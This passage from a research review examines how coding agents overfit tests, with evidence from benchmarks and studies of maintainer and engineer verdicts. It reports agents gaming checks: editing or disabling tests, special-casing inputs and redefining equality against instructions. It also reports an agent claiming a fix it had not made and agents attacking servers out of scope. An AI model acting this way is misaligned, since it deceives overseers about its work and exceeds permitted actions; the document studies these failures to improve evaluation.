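| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.1% | 62.2% | 83.7% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.2% | 66.8% | 85.9% | 7.1% |
| Kimi-K3 | 33.1% | 40.6% | 80.2% | 6.0% |

GPT-5.6-sol scored highest in the last column, with 57 of the 619 tasks, but its lead over the two Claude models was not statistically significant.

The standard in the last column is very demanding because each task has about 133 patches on average. If a set of tests classified each patch correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors, it would classify all 133 correctly on only about 26% of tasks. Lu and colleagues also left out tasks whose faults all their trial agents could easily reproduce, so the remaining tasks are harder than usual.

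The middle columns are more relevant to an agent choosing among a few patches. GPT-5.6-sol's tests rejected most incorrect patches but accepted only half of the correct ones. An agent that relied on them would often discard a good repair or keep revising it. Claude Opus 4.8's tests were more balanced, accepting 76.5% of correct patches and rejecting 74.1% of incorrect ones, but they were free of mistakes on only 5.5% of tasks.

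Some of these mistakes come from requirements that the issue does not state. In one task, the web server Caddy failed to start when a setting listed more than one network address. The test that GPT-5.6-sol wrote failed on the faulty version and passed with the reference patch. But it ignored the order of the addresses, which the official tests check, so it accepted a patch that they reject. It also required an error message when the list was empty, which the official tests do not, so it rejected a patch that they accept. The issue did not specify either behaviour.

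## Maintainers' verdicts on passing patches, and tests that reject valid ones, 2025 to 2026

When an issue leaves a choice open, the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, are probably the best judges of a patch. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), by the research organisation METR, reports how four maintainers judged patches that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified. METR concluded that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of these patches, even after allowing for inconsistency in their judgements.

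### Four maintainers and 296 agent patches

METR recruited two maintainers of the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one of the documentation generator Sphinx, and one of the testing framework pytest. These projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The 296 patches came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The other 31 had failed, and METR used them to check whether the tests were rejecting good patches.

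The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, much as they would any contribution, and METR did not tell them which came from a model. They either accepted each patch or requested changes and gave their main reason. METR removed leftover debugging files and asked the maintainers not to object to missing tests, which favoured the agents.

To measure the reviewers' inconsistency, METR also gave them 47 human patches that the projects had already merged. The reviewers accepted 68%. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with accepted patches for 34% of tasks scores 50% after adjustment. The test scores needed no adjustment because every human patch passes the tests.

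On average, the adjusted acceptance rate was 24.2 percentage points below the test score. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. These figures imply that the agents passed the tests on about 58% of tasks and that maintainers accepted their patches on about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. Maintainers therefore accepted about 39% of the agent patches that passed the tests, compared with 68% of the human patches.

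The evidence for a gap is strong, but its size is uncertain. The adjustment assumes that maintainers reject good agent patches as often as good human ones, and it relies on only 47 human patches. With a sample that small, the true acceptance rate for human patches could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%, which would put the gap between about 16 and 29 points. METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty. The gap also varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest, where one person did all the reviewing.

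### Wrong behaviour and poor style

Maintainers could reject a patch because it did not properly resolve the issue, broke other code, or was poorly written, for instance verbose or inconsistent with the project's conventions. Only the first two reasons, which correspond roughly to incomplete fixes and regressions, indicate overfitting. A poorly written patch may still behave correctly on every input, so the share of rejected patches is not an overfitting rate.

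The reasons for rejection varied between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more functional faults in its passing patches. Claude 4 Opus passed more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers accepted hardly any more of its patches because many of the additional passing ones had poor code quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved mainly in code quality. GPT-5 was much weaker than the Anthropic models in that area. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* quotes METR as saying that "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections came from basic functional errors.

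METR also asked the maintainers how close each patch was to being ready to merge, a measure that gives less weight to finishing touches. They rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% ready. The same arithmetic as before gives an estimate of about 59% for the passing agent patches. Small disagreements of taste are therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, although poor style could have lowered these ratings too.

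### Limits of the study, and later models

METR does not claim that the models could not produce acceptable patches. Each agent had one attempt, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after review, and better instructions might have prevented many of the complaints. The reviewers also lacked their usual automated checks and may have recognised some of the human patches. The study covers one benchmark and one agent set-up, and includes no model later than Claude 4.5 Sonnet. According to The Decoder, Joel Becker, one of the researchers, expects that even a two- to tenfold gap would close quickly at the current rate of progress.

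The study provides little evidence about the trend. Acceptance rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference fell to 4.1 points and was no longer statistically significant when METR left out GPT-5. *Are LLMs not getting better*, a post on the forum LessWrong, fitted several curves to METR's acceptance rates. A flat line fitted better than a gentle upward slope (error scores of 0.0100 and 0.0129), and the post concluded that language models had not improved at programming for over a year. Five models are too few to support that conclusion. Acceptance also depends partly on style, so GPT-5's poor code quality could hide an improvement in how well patches work.

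The nearest thing to a follow-up is FrontierCode, a benchmark of whether maintainers would merge a model's code. Cognition, which sells a coding agent, says in *Introducing FrontierCode* that it worked with the maintainers of 36 open-source projects. FrontierCode uses quality rubrics and different tasks, so its results cannot be used to tell whether the gap that METR found has narrowed.

### Engineers' verdicts at Google and Meta

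In *Evaluating Agent-based Program Repair at Google*, Rondon, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested Passerine, an agent running on Gemini 1.5 Pro, on 178 faults in Google's own code, with 20 attempts at each fault. Three of the researchers then read the patches that passed the tests and counted a patch as valid if it had the same effect as the developers' fix.

*Catching Developers in the Flow* (Ziftci, Greene and colleagues, 2026) describes FlowAgent, which repairs test failures that Google engineers encounter before submitting a change. It runs on a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro and suggests a fix only after the tests pass. Three experienced developers judged its fixes for 195 randomly selected failures from 37 teams.

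| Agent and type of fault | Faults | With a passing patch | With a patch judged correct | Correct as a share of passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passerine, memory and threading faults | 50 | 39 (78%) | 31 (62%) | 79% |
| Passerine, tests that depend on their order | 50 | 34 (68%) | 12 (24%) | 35% |
| Passerine, faults reported by people | 78 | 20 (25.6%) | 14 (17.9%) | 70% |
| FlowAgent, failures in new changes | 195 | 195 | 131 (67%) | 67% |

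A fault counts in Passerine's figures if at least one of the 20 attempts succeeded. A developer who took the first passing patch could do worse than the last column suggests.

The second row shows overfitting to a single tested case. These faults make a test fail when the tests run in a particular order, and the acceptance check used only one order. A patch could make the tests pass in that order without removing the dependence on order. Rondon and colleagues suggest trying more orders. For the faults reported by people, the agent never saw the tests, which came from the developers' fix and were harder to pass by accident.

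Some of FlowAgent's suggestions resemble GenProg's deletions. It told the test runner to ignore a failing test, wrapped a check in code that discarded the error, and in some cases undid the engineer's own change, despite instructions not to revert changes or disable tests. It can edit the tests as well as the program, so it can make a failure disappear without repairing anything. Ziftci and colleagues are adding a step to detect such fixes. Other suggestions were close to correct, such as one that asserted a count was greater than 2 when it should have asserted that the count equalled 3.

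Adoption figures are harder to interpret because they don't measure correctness. Google's engineers opened FlowAgent's fixes for 65,069 changes and applied them for 28,554 (44%), but some typed in a correct fix by hand or had already solved the problem themselves. *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* reports that engineers at Meta reviewed 1,285 of an agent's patches between February and April 2025 and merged 405 (31.5%).

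Further checks can raise the share of correct patches that engineers see. In *Abstain and Validate*, Cambronero, Tufano and colleagues (2025) studied patches for 198 crashes at Google in which a program had tried to use missing data. Their system first runs builds and tests. A language model then uses the bug report and the original code to describe what a correct fix should do, and judges the patch against that description. Code owners or other reviewers confirmed 38% of patches as correct without this filter and 62% of those that passed it.

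Rondon and colleagues also excluded from their evaluation faults whose tests required a "magic constant", a new name or value that nobody could work out from the bug report or the existing code. An agent could repair such a fault properly and still fail the test. SWE-bench Verified contains tasks with the same defect.

### Tests that reject valid patches

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, which it had helped to create. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious defects in the tests or the description of 59.4% of these tasks:

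- **Overly strict tests** (35.5%) require a particular way of writing the fix. In one task, users of pylint, which checks Python code, wanted its diagrams to include type information. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the issue. A working patch that uses any other name fails.
- **Missing requirements** (18.8%) are features that the tests check but the description leaves out. One SymPy task came from a pull request that fixed three faults in the same function. The description covers one of them, and the tests cover all three.
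- **Other defects** account for the remaining 5.1%.

OpenAI chose tasks that were difficult for a strong model, so 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark, as Wu and colleagues also point out. OpenAI found 82 flawed tasks, which means at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks are flawed. Epoch AI, a research group, had estimated only 5% to 10%.

Strict tests also reward models that have seen the answer. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One of them, in Django, required a new parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

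OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. The best models' scores on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of these tasks for closer review. AI agents then investigated each flagged task by running tests and reading the repository, and a researcher made the final decision. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task separately. The agent-assisted review judged 200 of the 731 tasks (27.4%) broken, and the engineers judged 249 (34.1%) broken. OpenAI summarises this as about 30%, although neither review covered the tasks the filter had passed.

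Besides overly strict tests and missing requirements, OpenAI found misleading prompts, which point the agent towards the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests. All three defects can make a valid patch fail, while low-coverage tests let incomplete fixes pass. Engineers considered low coverage the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review.

If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model with a score of 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Low coverage could explain many of these passes. Others may come from the model guessing or remembering what the tests require.

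### How often strict tests change the result

Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, looked for overly strict tests in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each task's description and tests, and asked whether every reasonable, correct fix would pass. They flagged a task only if both models answered no. On tasks that people had already assessed, this method caught 89% of those with overly strict tests and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. It flagged 23% of the tasks in Verified and 35% of those in Pro.

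They then had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the tests for the flagged tasks in Verified. The loosened tests still had to fail on the faulty program and accept the reference patch. Of 2,186 agent patches that had failed only the tests for the issue itself, 61% now passed. At most, this would add 33 to 60 solved tasks to each of the 30 leading agents' scores.

A patch can pass a loosened test and still be wrong. When Aggarwal and Hu forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the previously failed patches passed. Most of these came from five tasks, and in four of the five, the patches they inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one. When the model could leave tests unchanged and did not see the judges' comments, it changed no tests on the unflagged tasks, while 49% of the previously failed patches on flagged tasks passed. However, the same model had been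 one of the judges, so the flagging and the loosening were not independent.

These results conflict with METR's check on failing patches, in which the tests had rejected valid work on only one of 27 tasks. METR's sample was small and not random, but its reviewers were maintainers, who are better judges than a loosened test. If false rejection is as common as Aggarwal and Hu's results suggest, METR's gap is somewhat too large, because METR counted every patch that failed the tests as one maintainers would reject.

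Tests added to catch more wrong patches can also reject valid ones. In SWE-ABS, the added tests for 53 of 500 tasks were tied to the reference patch. Wu and colleagues caution that this figure is a share of tasks and does not measure how many valid patches the new tests would have rejected.

### What a failed test shows about the request

The definition of a correct patch in the first section assumes one intended output, f(x), for each input, but many issues are loose enough to allow several. Let A(x) be the set of outputs that the request allows for input x, p(x) the patched program's output, and r(x) the reference patch's output. The patch satisfies the request if p(x) is in A(x) for every valid x, but a strict test checks whether p(x) = r(x). Failing that test proves the patch wrong only if r(x) is the only output in A(x). Otherwise, the agent may have chosen a different allowed output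 from the developers.

One of Aggarwal and Hu's examples concerns a Django form field for dates, which crashed when given an extremely large year, month or day. The requested fix was to stop the crash. The issue did not specify what the field should return instead, but the test accepts only the text "0-0-0". A patch that returns the submitted values, as the field already does for other invalid dates, stops the crash but fails the test. The benchmark records the issue as unresolved, which looks like underreach, although the agent made the requested fix.

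In the SymPy task, the test can even reward overreach. An agent that repairs only the fault in the description fails, because passing also requires repairing two faults that the description doesn't mention. A maintainer might welcome the extra repairs, but an agent that made only the requested one did what it was asked to do.

To show that an agent departed from its request, an evaluator therefore has to identify a requirement, stated in the request or clearly implied by the existing code, that the patch violates. A failed test is not enough on its own, although many failing patches are wrong.

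### A record of the evidence behind each verdict

Wu and colleagues propose that evaluators record five kinds of information about each verdict on a patch. The last column of the table below gives an invented example for the Django patch that returns the submitted values.

| Part of the record | What the evaluator writes down | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Test provenance and exposure | Where each test came from and what the agent saw of it | From the developers' pull request; the agent saw neither the test nor its result |
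| Behavioural scope | Which behaviour the tests cover | The value returned for a very large date |
| Oracle basis and dependence | Where the expected output came from, and what the judge shares with the patch's author | The developers' fix, which returns "0-0-0" |
| Execution integrity | Software versions, skipped tests, errors, time limits and repeated runs | The test ran fully and failed in all three runs |
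| Label adjudication | The final decision, the evidence for it and any doubt or disagreement | The crash is gone and the issue allows other values; correct, with one reviewer unsure |

With only the test result, the entry would read "failed". Readers can see from the full record that the failure was over an output the issue did not specify.

An evaluator can call a test held out only if the agent received neither its contents nor its results before settling on a patch. A test counts as visible even if the agent learned only whether its patch had passed, because repeated results can guide a search. The evaluator also needs to note separately when the same model wrote both the test and the patch.

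Wu and colleagues would also keep uncertain verdicts, such as the 51 in the PatchDiff study, as a separate category. They recommend reporting how many valid patches each check keeps, how many wrong ones it catches, and what it costs. Evaluators should separate audits that use the developers' fix from checks that can be run while an issue is still open.

The five parts do not add up to a score, and strong evidence on one does not automatically make up for weak evidence on another. Wu and colleagues used the record to compare 33 earlier studies, but they have not measured whether different people would fill it in consistently or tested whether it would save reviewers work.

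## What repair research predicts for coding agents, and where the comparison fails

Repair tools and coding agents both revise code until some check accepts it. If this shared method causes their errors, research on the older tools should help to predict how agents go wrong. It suggests four predictions:

1. When one check decides success, patches that delete code or special-case the tested input will keep appearing, because they are cheap ways to pass.
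2. More attempts against the same imperfect check will let more wrong patches through.
3. Damage to behaviour that no test covers will go unnoticed, so counts of overreach will be too low.
4. Information beyond the tests will help to choose between patches that pass them.

The evidence on agents mostly supports these predictions, although extra information helps less reliably than repair research would suggest.

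### Deletion and special-casing

Removing the code that fails takes one step, as in Kali's patches, while a real repair requires some understanding of what the code is for. An agent that cannot find the real repair can still make easy edits such as deletion.

Security faults are a good place to look for overfitting because many benchmarks accept a patch once a single known attack no longer crashes the program. Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, collected 112 past faults from 84 projects in C, C++, Go and Rust. They checked each patch against the known attack and then against the tests that the project's developers had added with their own fix.

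| Model | Faults where the patch stopped the attack | Faults where it passed the developers' tests | Attack-stopping patches that failed those tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 43.8% | 43.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 48.2% | 43.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 60.7% | 32.7% |

Le and colleagues explain that a patch can stop an attack by cutting short the code that crashes, disabling the feature, or special-casing the attack input. They did not count how often each happened, so the last column does not show how often patches relied on deletion or special-casing. Some of the failures may also concern behaviour the bug report never mentioned.

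A fault in PHP shows the difference between correcting a bug and only preventing the crash. PHP's `range` function, which lists the values between two limits, crashed when the limits were the number 9.9 and an empty array. The developers corrected the condition that decides how to treat the two limits. A more defensive patch could raise an error whenever the function was about to read a non-text value as text. That would stop the crash and pass PHP's existing tests, but it would also reject 9.9 together with the text "0", which PHP is meant to convert and accept.

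Another experiment suggests that agents fit their patches to an attack they can see. Le and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.0 on the 62 Go faults with and without the attack's source code. Its patches stopped the attack for 59 faults with the source code and 43 without, but they passed the developers' tests for only 30 faults with it and 26 without. Each condition was run once, so the exact numbers are uncertain.

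In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured shortcuts directly by giving agents tests that contradict the written request. They took tasks from SWE-bench and from LiveCodeBench, a collection of self-contained programming problems, and had a language model alter the tests in one of two ways. A "one-off" change replaces a single expected value, for example changing the expected result of f(2) from 4 to 5. A "conflicting" change keeps the original check and adds one that contradicts it. For SWE-bench, the researchers discarded any altered tests that the reference patch or the unpatched program passed.

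The agents had instructions to follow the written request, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was flawed. An agent could pass only by violating the request. GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one-off changes and 54% of those with conflicting changes, where Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% and o3 passed 49%. Shortcuts were much rarer on the simpler LiveCodeBench problems, where GPT-5 passed 2.9% of the tasks with one-off changes.

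Zhong and colleagues found that agents used four methods to pass the tests. Some edited the tests, and others special-cased the tested input. A few redefined equality so that every comparison succeeded, or counted the test's calls to a function and changed the answer accordingly. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of their passes, while GPT-5 and o3 used all four methods. On the one-off tasks, OpenAI's models mostly special-cased the input.

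These rates do not show how often agents cheat on ordinary work, because no honest patch could pass the tests in ImpossibleBench. A repair tool is in a similar position when its search space contains no correct patch. The agents could also have stopped and reported the problem, as the instructions asked.

### More attempts against the same tests

Suppose that a model writes a correct patch with probability p on each attempt, and that the tests accept every correct patch and a fraction f of the wrong ones. An attempt then passes with probability s = p + f(1 − p). If the model submits its first passing patch and gives up after N attempts, the chance that it submits a correct patch is

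(p / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

This is a simple case of a formula that Iyengar (2026) derives in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* for choosing at random among the passing candidates. A random choice is as likely to be correct as the first passing candidate. The first factor is the share of passing patches that are correct, and more attempts don't improve it. The second factor is the chance that at least one attempt passes, which approaches 1 as N grows.

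On a single task, extra attempts produce more correct patches and more wrong ones in a fixed ratio. The ratio gets worse when tasks differ in difficulty. In an invented example, a model attempts 100 tasks with tests that accept 10% of wrong patches. Half of its attempts are correct on 50 easy tasks, but only 1% are correct on the other 50.

| Attempts allowed | Tasks with a correct patch | Tasks with a wrong patch | Tasks with no patch | Wrong share of submitted patches |
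|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 | 7 | 67 | 23% |
| 5 | 47 | 24 | 29 | 34% |
| 20 | 50 | 45 | 5 | 48% |
| 100 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50% |

Raising the limit from 5 to 20 attempts adds about 3 correct patches and 21 wrong ones. By then the model has finished nearly all the easy tasks and is working on the hard ones, where about nine in ten passing patches are wrong. If a wrong patch does as much harm as a correct one does good, the best limit in this example is three attempts.

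Real models show the same pattern. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had models write at least 200 solutions to each problem in HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises. They accepted solutions that passed the original tests, then checked them with a much larger suite. The share of accepted solutions that were wrong rose with the number of attempts, steeply for Llama 3.1 70B and more gradually for the Code Llama models. When the researchers assumed that a wrong solution does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they examined, even with free computing, and when they assumed enough harm, the best limit was zero.

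Resampling also could not make up for a weak model. Among solutions that passed the original tests, a larger share were wrong when they came from weaker models. For some of these models, passing solutions were correct less often than a single attempt by GPT-4o, so no number of attempts could match GPT-4o's accuracy.

HumanEval's problems are tiny, the models date from 2024 or earlier, and the attempts were independent, whereas an agent usually revises one patch in response to feedback. Revision seems to carry the same risk. In ImpossibleBench, allowing several submissions with feedback raised the average pass rate on the normal SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, but raised the cheating rate on the conflicting tasks from 33% to 38%. Ahmed and colleagues saw a similar rise in wrong patches when models revised their work against tests they had written themselves. Wrong patches also increased when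 SPR and Prophet searched larger spaces.

### Damage that no test records

Benchmark tests concentrate on the requested change, so an unrequested change elsewhere in the program may not affect the score.

Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, looked for unneeded edits in 7,660 successful patches from 18 models. They divided each patch into blocks of changed lines, undid one block at a time, and reran the benchmark's tests. They called a block unneeded if the tests still passed without it. On SWE-bench Verified, about 11% of the code blocks in an average patch were unneeded. For most of these blocks, the researchers then ran the affected code with and without the block. Of the blocks they tried, 89% changed the program's behaviour in ways the benchmark's tests did not detect, for example by raising or suppressing an error.

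A code block may be useful even if the tests pass without it. Goel and colleagues therefore graded the developers' patches in the same way. On average, 88.7% of the blocks in an agent's patch were needed to pass the tests, compared with 86.4% for developers. When blocks also counted as needed if they matched a change in behaviour made by the developers' patch, agents fell 4.5 percentage points behind. That standard favours the developers because it uses their own patch as the reference. The results don't establish whether agents overreach more than people do.

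Patch size is a misleading measure of how much unneeded code a model leaves. On SWE-bench Verified, the typical model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers did, but 61% of the extra edits were tests and 13% were documentation. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of larger features, 58% of the extra edits were code, and models that solved more tasks tended to leave more unneeded code.

Goel and colleagues tried to clean up the patches automatically by removing every block that neither the agent's own tests nor the project's existing tests required. This removed 67% of the unneeded code, but more than half of the removed blocks were needed, mostly for behaviour that none of those tests covered, and 11% of the cleaned patches no longer solved the task. This is a mild version of what happened with Kali. Asking the models to justify each block of their own patches was safer, but it found only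 36% of the unneeded code.

Some damage appears only when later work depends on it. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten models chains of 20 requests based on the histories of 140 Python projects. Each request came in a new conversation and built on the code left by earlier ones. After every request, hidden tests checked the new behaviour and all the earlier behaviour, but the agent never saw the results.

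In 23% to 43% of the attempts, depending on the model, a test that had been passing broke. The broken test usually covered one of the agent's own earlier requests. On average, the agents completed 95% of requests taken one at a time but only 51% of the chains. A request that started from broken code failed about twice as often as one that started from working code. When Cuadron and Gupta had models classify the failed requests, the most common cause for nine of the ten agents was damage to behaviour unrelated to the request.

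An agent's own tests often fail to reveal such damage:

- In *TensorBench* (2026), which uses a framework for numerical computing, regressions accompanied 44% of the failures of Codex 5.3 and 65% of those of Gemini 3.1. In 19 of Codex 5.5's failures, every test that the agent had added passed while an existing test broke.
- *ANTE* (2026) describes a Django patch that passed all the tests for the issue but broke logins for projects with custom user models. The agent had tried to run the login tests, could not get them to start, and relied on its own script. Fourteen other attempts in the same experiment ended in the same way.
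- *RepoClean* (2026) asks agents to remove obsolete code. In one task, Kimi deleted an interface that the program still needed and then wrote a test confirming that it was gone. The new test passed, but an existing one failed.

The researchers could count these regressions because other tests happened to cover the damaged behaviour. They would have missed any regression that no test covered, so the count may be too low. Gaps in the tests also hide incomplete fixes, so these results do not show that agents overreach more often than they underreach.

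### Information beyond the tests

Prophet used patterns from human patches to choose between patches that passed the tests. For an agent's patches, a second model given the request and the code could provide information that the tests don't.

Iyengar examined 22 patches for each of 492 issues in SWE-bench Verified, all written by the same agent. A language model had estimated the probability that each patch was correct. Given one correct and one wrong patch for the same issue, the model gave the correct one a higher probability about 75% of the time.

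Filtering helped only when there were several patches to choose from. With one patch per issue, rejecting any that scored below 0.5 lowered the share of issues solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the filter discarded correct patches and left no alternative. The best plan used no filter for one patch, a lenient filter for two, and a stricter one for four or more. Across group sizes from one to 16, this plan solved about three percentage points more issues than picking a patch at random. The share of issues solved counts an empty answer as a failure, which puts filters at a disadvantage because returning nothing is often safer than returning a wrong patch.

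Cuadron and Gupta's results are much less encouraging. They gave each of ten models 2,180 finished implementations to review, half of them correct. On average, the models judged 53% correctly. The four Claude models, two GLM models and Kimi K3 accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations. The three GPT models were stricter, but they rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones.

The two studies probably differ partly because they involved different types of error. Iyengar's patches came from an agent that solved about a third of its issues, so many of its mistakes may have been easy to spot. Cuadron and Gupta's reviewers judged the occasional mistakes of much stronger agents, which had already tested the code and reported it finished.

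Adding reviewers helps only if they make different mistakes. On mathematics problems, Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of eight model judges. A majority vote over nine judgements therefore did no better than a single judgement. On science questions, where the judges' mistakes overlapped less, nine judgements improved the final accuracy by up to 4.8 percentage points.

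Information from outside the agent was more useful, even in tiny amounts. When Cuadron and Gupta told the agents only that verification had failed, and allowed one round of repairs after each failed request, the average share of completed chains rose from 51% to 59%. For two models, one round that named the failing tests helped about as much as three rounds of the bare message. False alarms did little harm, since about 98% of unnecessary repair rounds left the code working. But the repairs raised the share of chains with a regression by 3 to 9 percentage points.

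### Training on test results

Unlike training, a search leaves the repair tool unchanged. If GenProg returns a deletion because the tests are weak, it is no more likely to delete code when it repairs the next fault, and better tests are enough to block the same patch. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training makes the actions in its successful attempts more likely. If success means passing the tests, a shortcut that passes earns the same reward as a real solution, and it may be the only way to earn a reward on a task the model can't otherwise solve. The model can then carry the habit into tasks with different tests.

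*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studies this in a simple setting. The model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, and it can edit both the problem file and the file that tests the answer. The paper counts an attempt as cheating if it passes the test without solving the original problem. Training eight small models on test results alone led only two of them to cheat.

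They then trained the other models on worked examples written by o4-mini, a stronger model, keeping only the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of these still contained cheating, because solutions that cheat also pass. After the same reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had not previously learned to cheat, cheated on 96% of the problems, nearly always by making the test accept anything. The behaviour also spread to ordinary programming exercises. Llama 3.1 8B, however, still hardly ever cheated.

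Explicit rules may not prevent this. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, on coding tasks that rewarded shortcuts. Its cheating rate rose from 3% to 38% on the impossible version of LiveCodeBench, but only slightly on the impossible version of SWE-bench. The researchers had first trained other versions of the model to follow written rules, including a rule never to game an evaluation. Those versions also learned to cheat on the coding tasks, even when training continued to reward following the rules.

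Both teams used small models and deliberately gave them an opportunity to cheat. Their experiments show that training can turn a shortcut into a habit, but not how often this happens when companies train their leading agents.

### Differences between repair tools and agents

Unlike GenProg, which took no instructions, a coding agent reads a description of its task, and the wording can greatly affect how often it cheats. On the LiveCodeBench tasks with conflicting tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loosely worded prompt but 1% of the time when told to stop and explain any flawed test. Agents can also ask for help. When Zhong and colleagues let them end a SWE-bench task by flagging it for a human, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, although Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less.

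Agents also use models trained on a lot of human code, so their patches are far better than those of the older tools. Only 5 of GenProg's 110 plausible patches were correct, whereas about 80% of the agent patches that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests also passed the stronger tests that Yu, Cao and colleagues wrote. The older tools' error rates are therefore no use for predicting those of agents, even where both fail in the same way.

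In other respects, agents have more ways to go wrong. Repair tools generally could not edit the tests, whereas editing the tests was the main way Claude models cheated in ImpossibleBench. Making the tests read-only stopped this, but not the other methods of cheating. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost zero, but agents then solved fewer of the ordinary tasks.

A repair tool also returns a patch only after the tests pass, while an agent decides for itself when it has finished. Gao describes a Django task in which an agent's edit broke a function that the test runner needed. Neither of the requested tests could start, but the agent reported that it had fixed the problem.

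Repair tools apply each candidate to a fresh copy of the program, so a failed attempt leaves nothing behind. An agent's actions accumulate within a task and across requests. *ANTE* mentions an agent that tried to undo its own edit, found the repository's index damaged, and spent its last five steps repairing it.

Agents can also act outside the repository. Le and colleagues observed Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, look up a fault in a Go package on the web, download the developers' fix and follow its approach. In another case the agent found the answer in the project's history, as a human developer might. Both patches passed the developers' tests, so the problem was closer to contamination than to overfitting.

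More serious cases of overreach have little to do with patches. Khursheed and colleagues cite an incident in which OpenAI agents attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, even though the agents had noted in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope. Repair researchers have no concept for this kind of overreach because they study whether a changed program behaves correctly, and never had to consider what a repair tool was permitted to do.

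### Faulty selection and disregarded instructions

One objection to the whole comparison is that overfitting and overreach can be different failures even when the patches are identical. A repair tool overfits when it selects an incorrect patch from those that pass the tests. Nobody had told GenProg to keep the features it deleted, whereas an agent that deletes a feature after being asked to keep it has disregarded an instruction.

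The objection does not weaken the comparison for many of the errors described above, because they were failures of selection. Cuadron and Gupta's agents submitted their work once their own tests had passed, but those tests barely reduced the chance of a mistake. When the agents learned that something was wrong, they often repaired it. They seem to have made an honest attempt to carry out the request but lacked a good way to check the result.

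ImpossibleBench shows the other kind of failure. The agents were given both the request and the tests, and the instructions stated which took priority, but many agents edited the tests anyway. Better selection among passing patches would not have helped, because every passing patch violated the request. Clearer instructions were not always enough either. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, stricter wording reduced GPT-5's cheating rate only from 66% to 54%, and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%.

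Training can turn developers' selection errors into a model's disregard for instructions. Developers make a selection error when they reward every solution that passes the tests, because some of those solutions are wrong. The model may learn shortcuts as a result and later use them against explicit instructions. Something close to this happened to the models that Khursheed and colleagues had trained on a rule against gaming evaluations.

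A reviewer often cannot tell from the finished patch which kind of failure occurred. An agent might add a special case for one input because it misread the issue or because it was deliberately trying to satisfy a test. The agent's record of its actions and reasoning can help, but not reliably. Language models that reviewed such records detected 86% to 89% of the cheating on ImpossibleBench's LiveCodeBench tasks, but only 42% to 65% on its SWE-bench tasks.

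### Signs of improvement

Newer models make fewer of these errors. In Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, 42% of attempts by Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released in May 2026, had a regression. The rate was 28% for Opus 5, from July, and 23% for Opus 5.5, from September. OpenAI's models improved less, from 42% for GPT-5.6-sol to 38% for GPT-6.1-sol and 35% for GPT-6 Astra. Opus 5.5 was also the most likely to repair an earlier mistake without being told about it.

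Test tampering has also declined in some models. Zhong and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. OpenAI's models improved less. Across all the models they tested, the more capable ones generally cheated more on the SWE-bench tasks.

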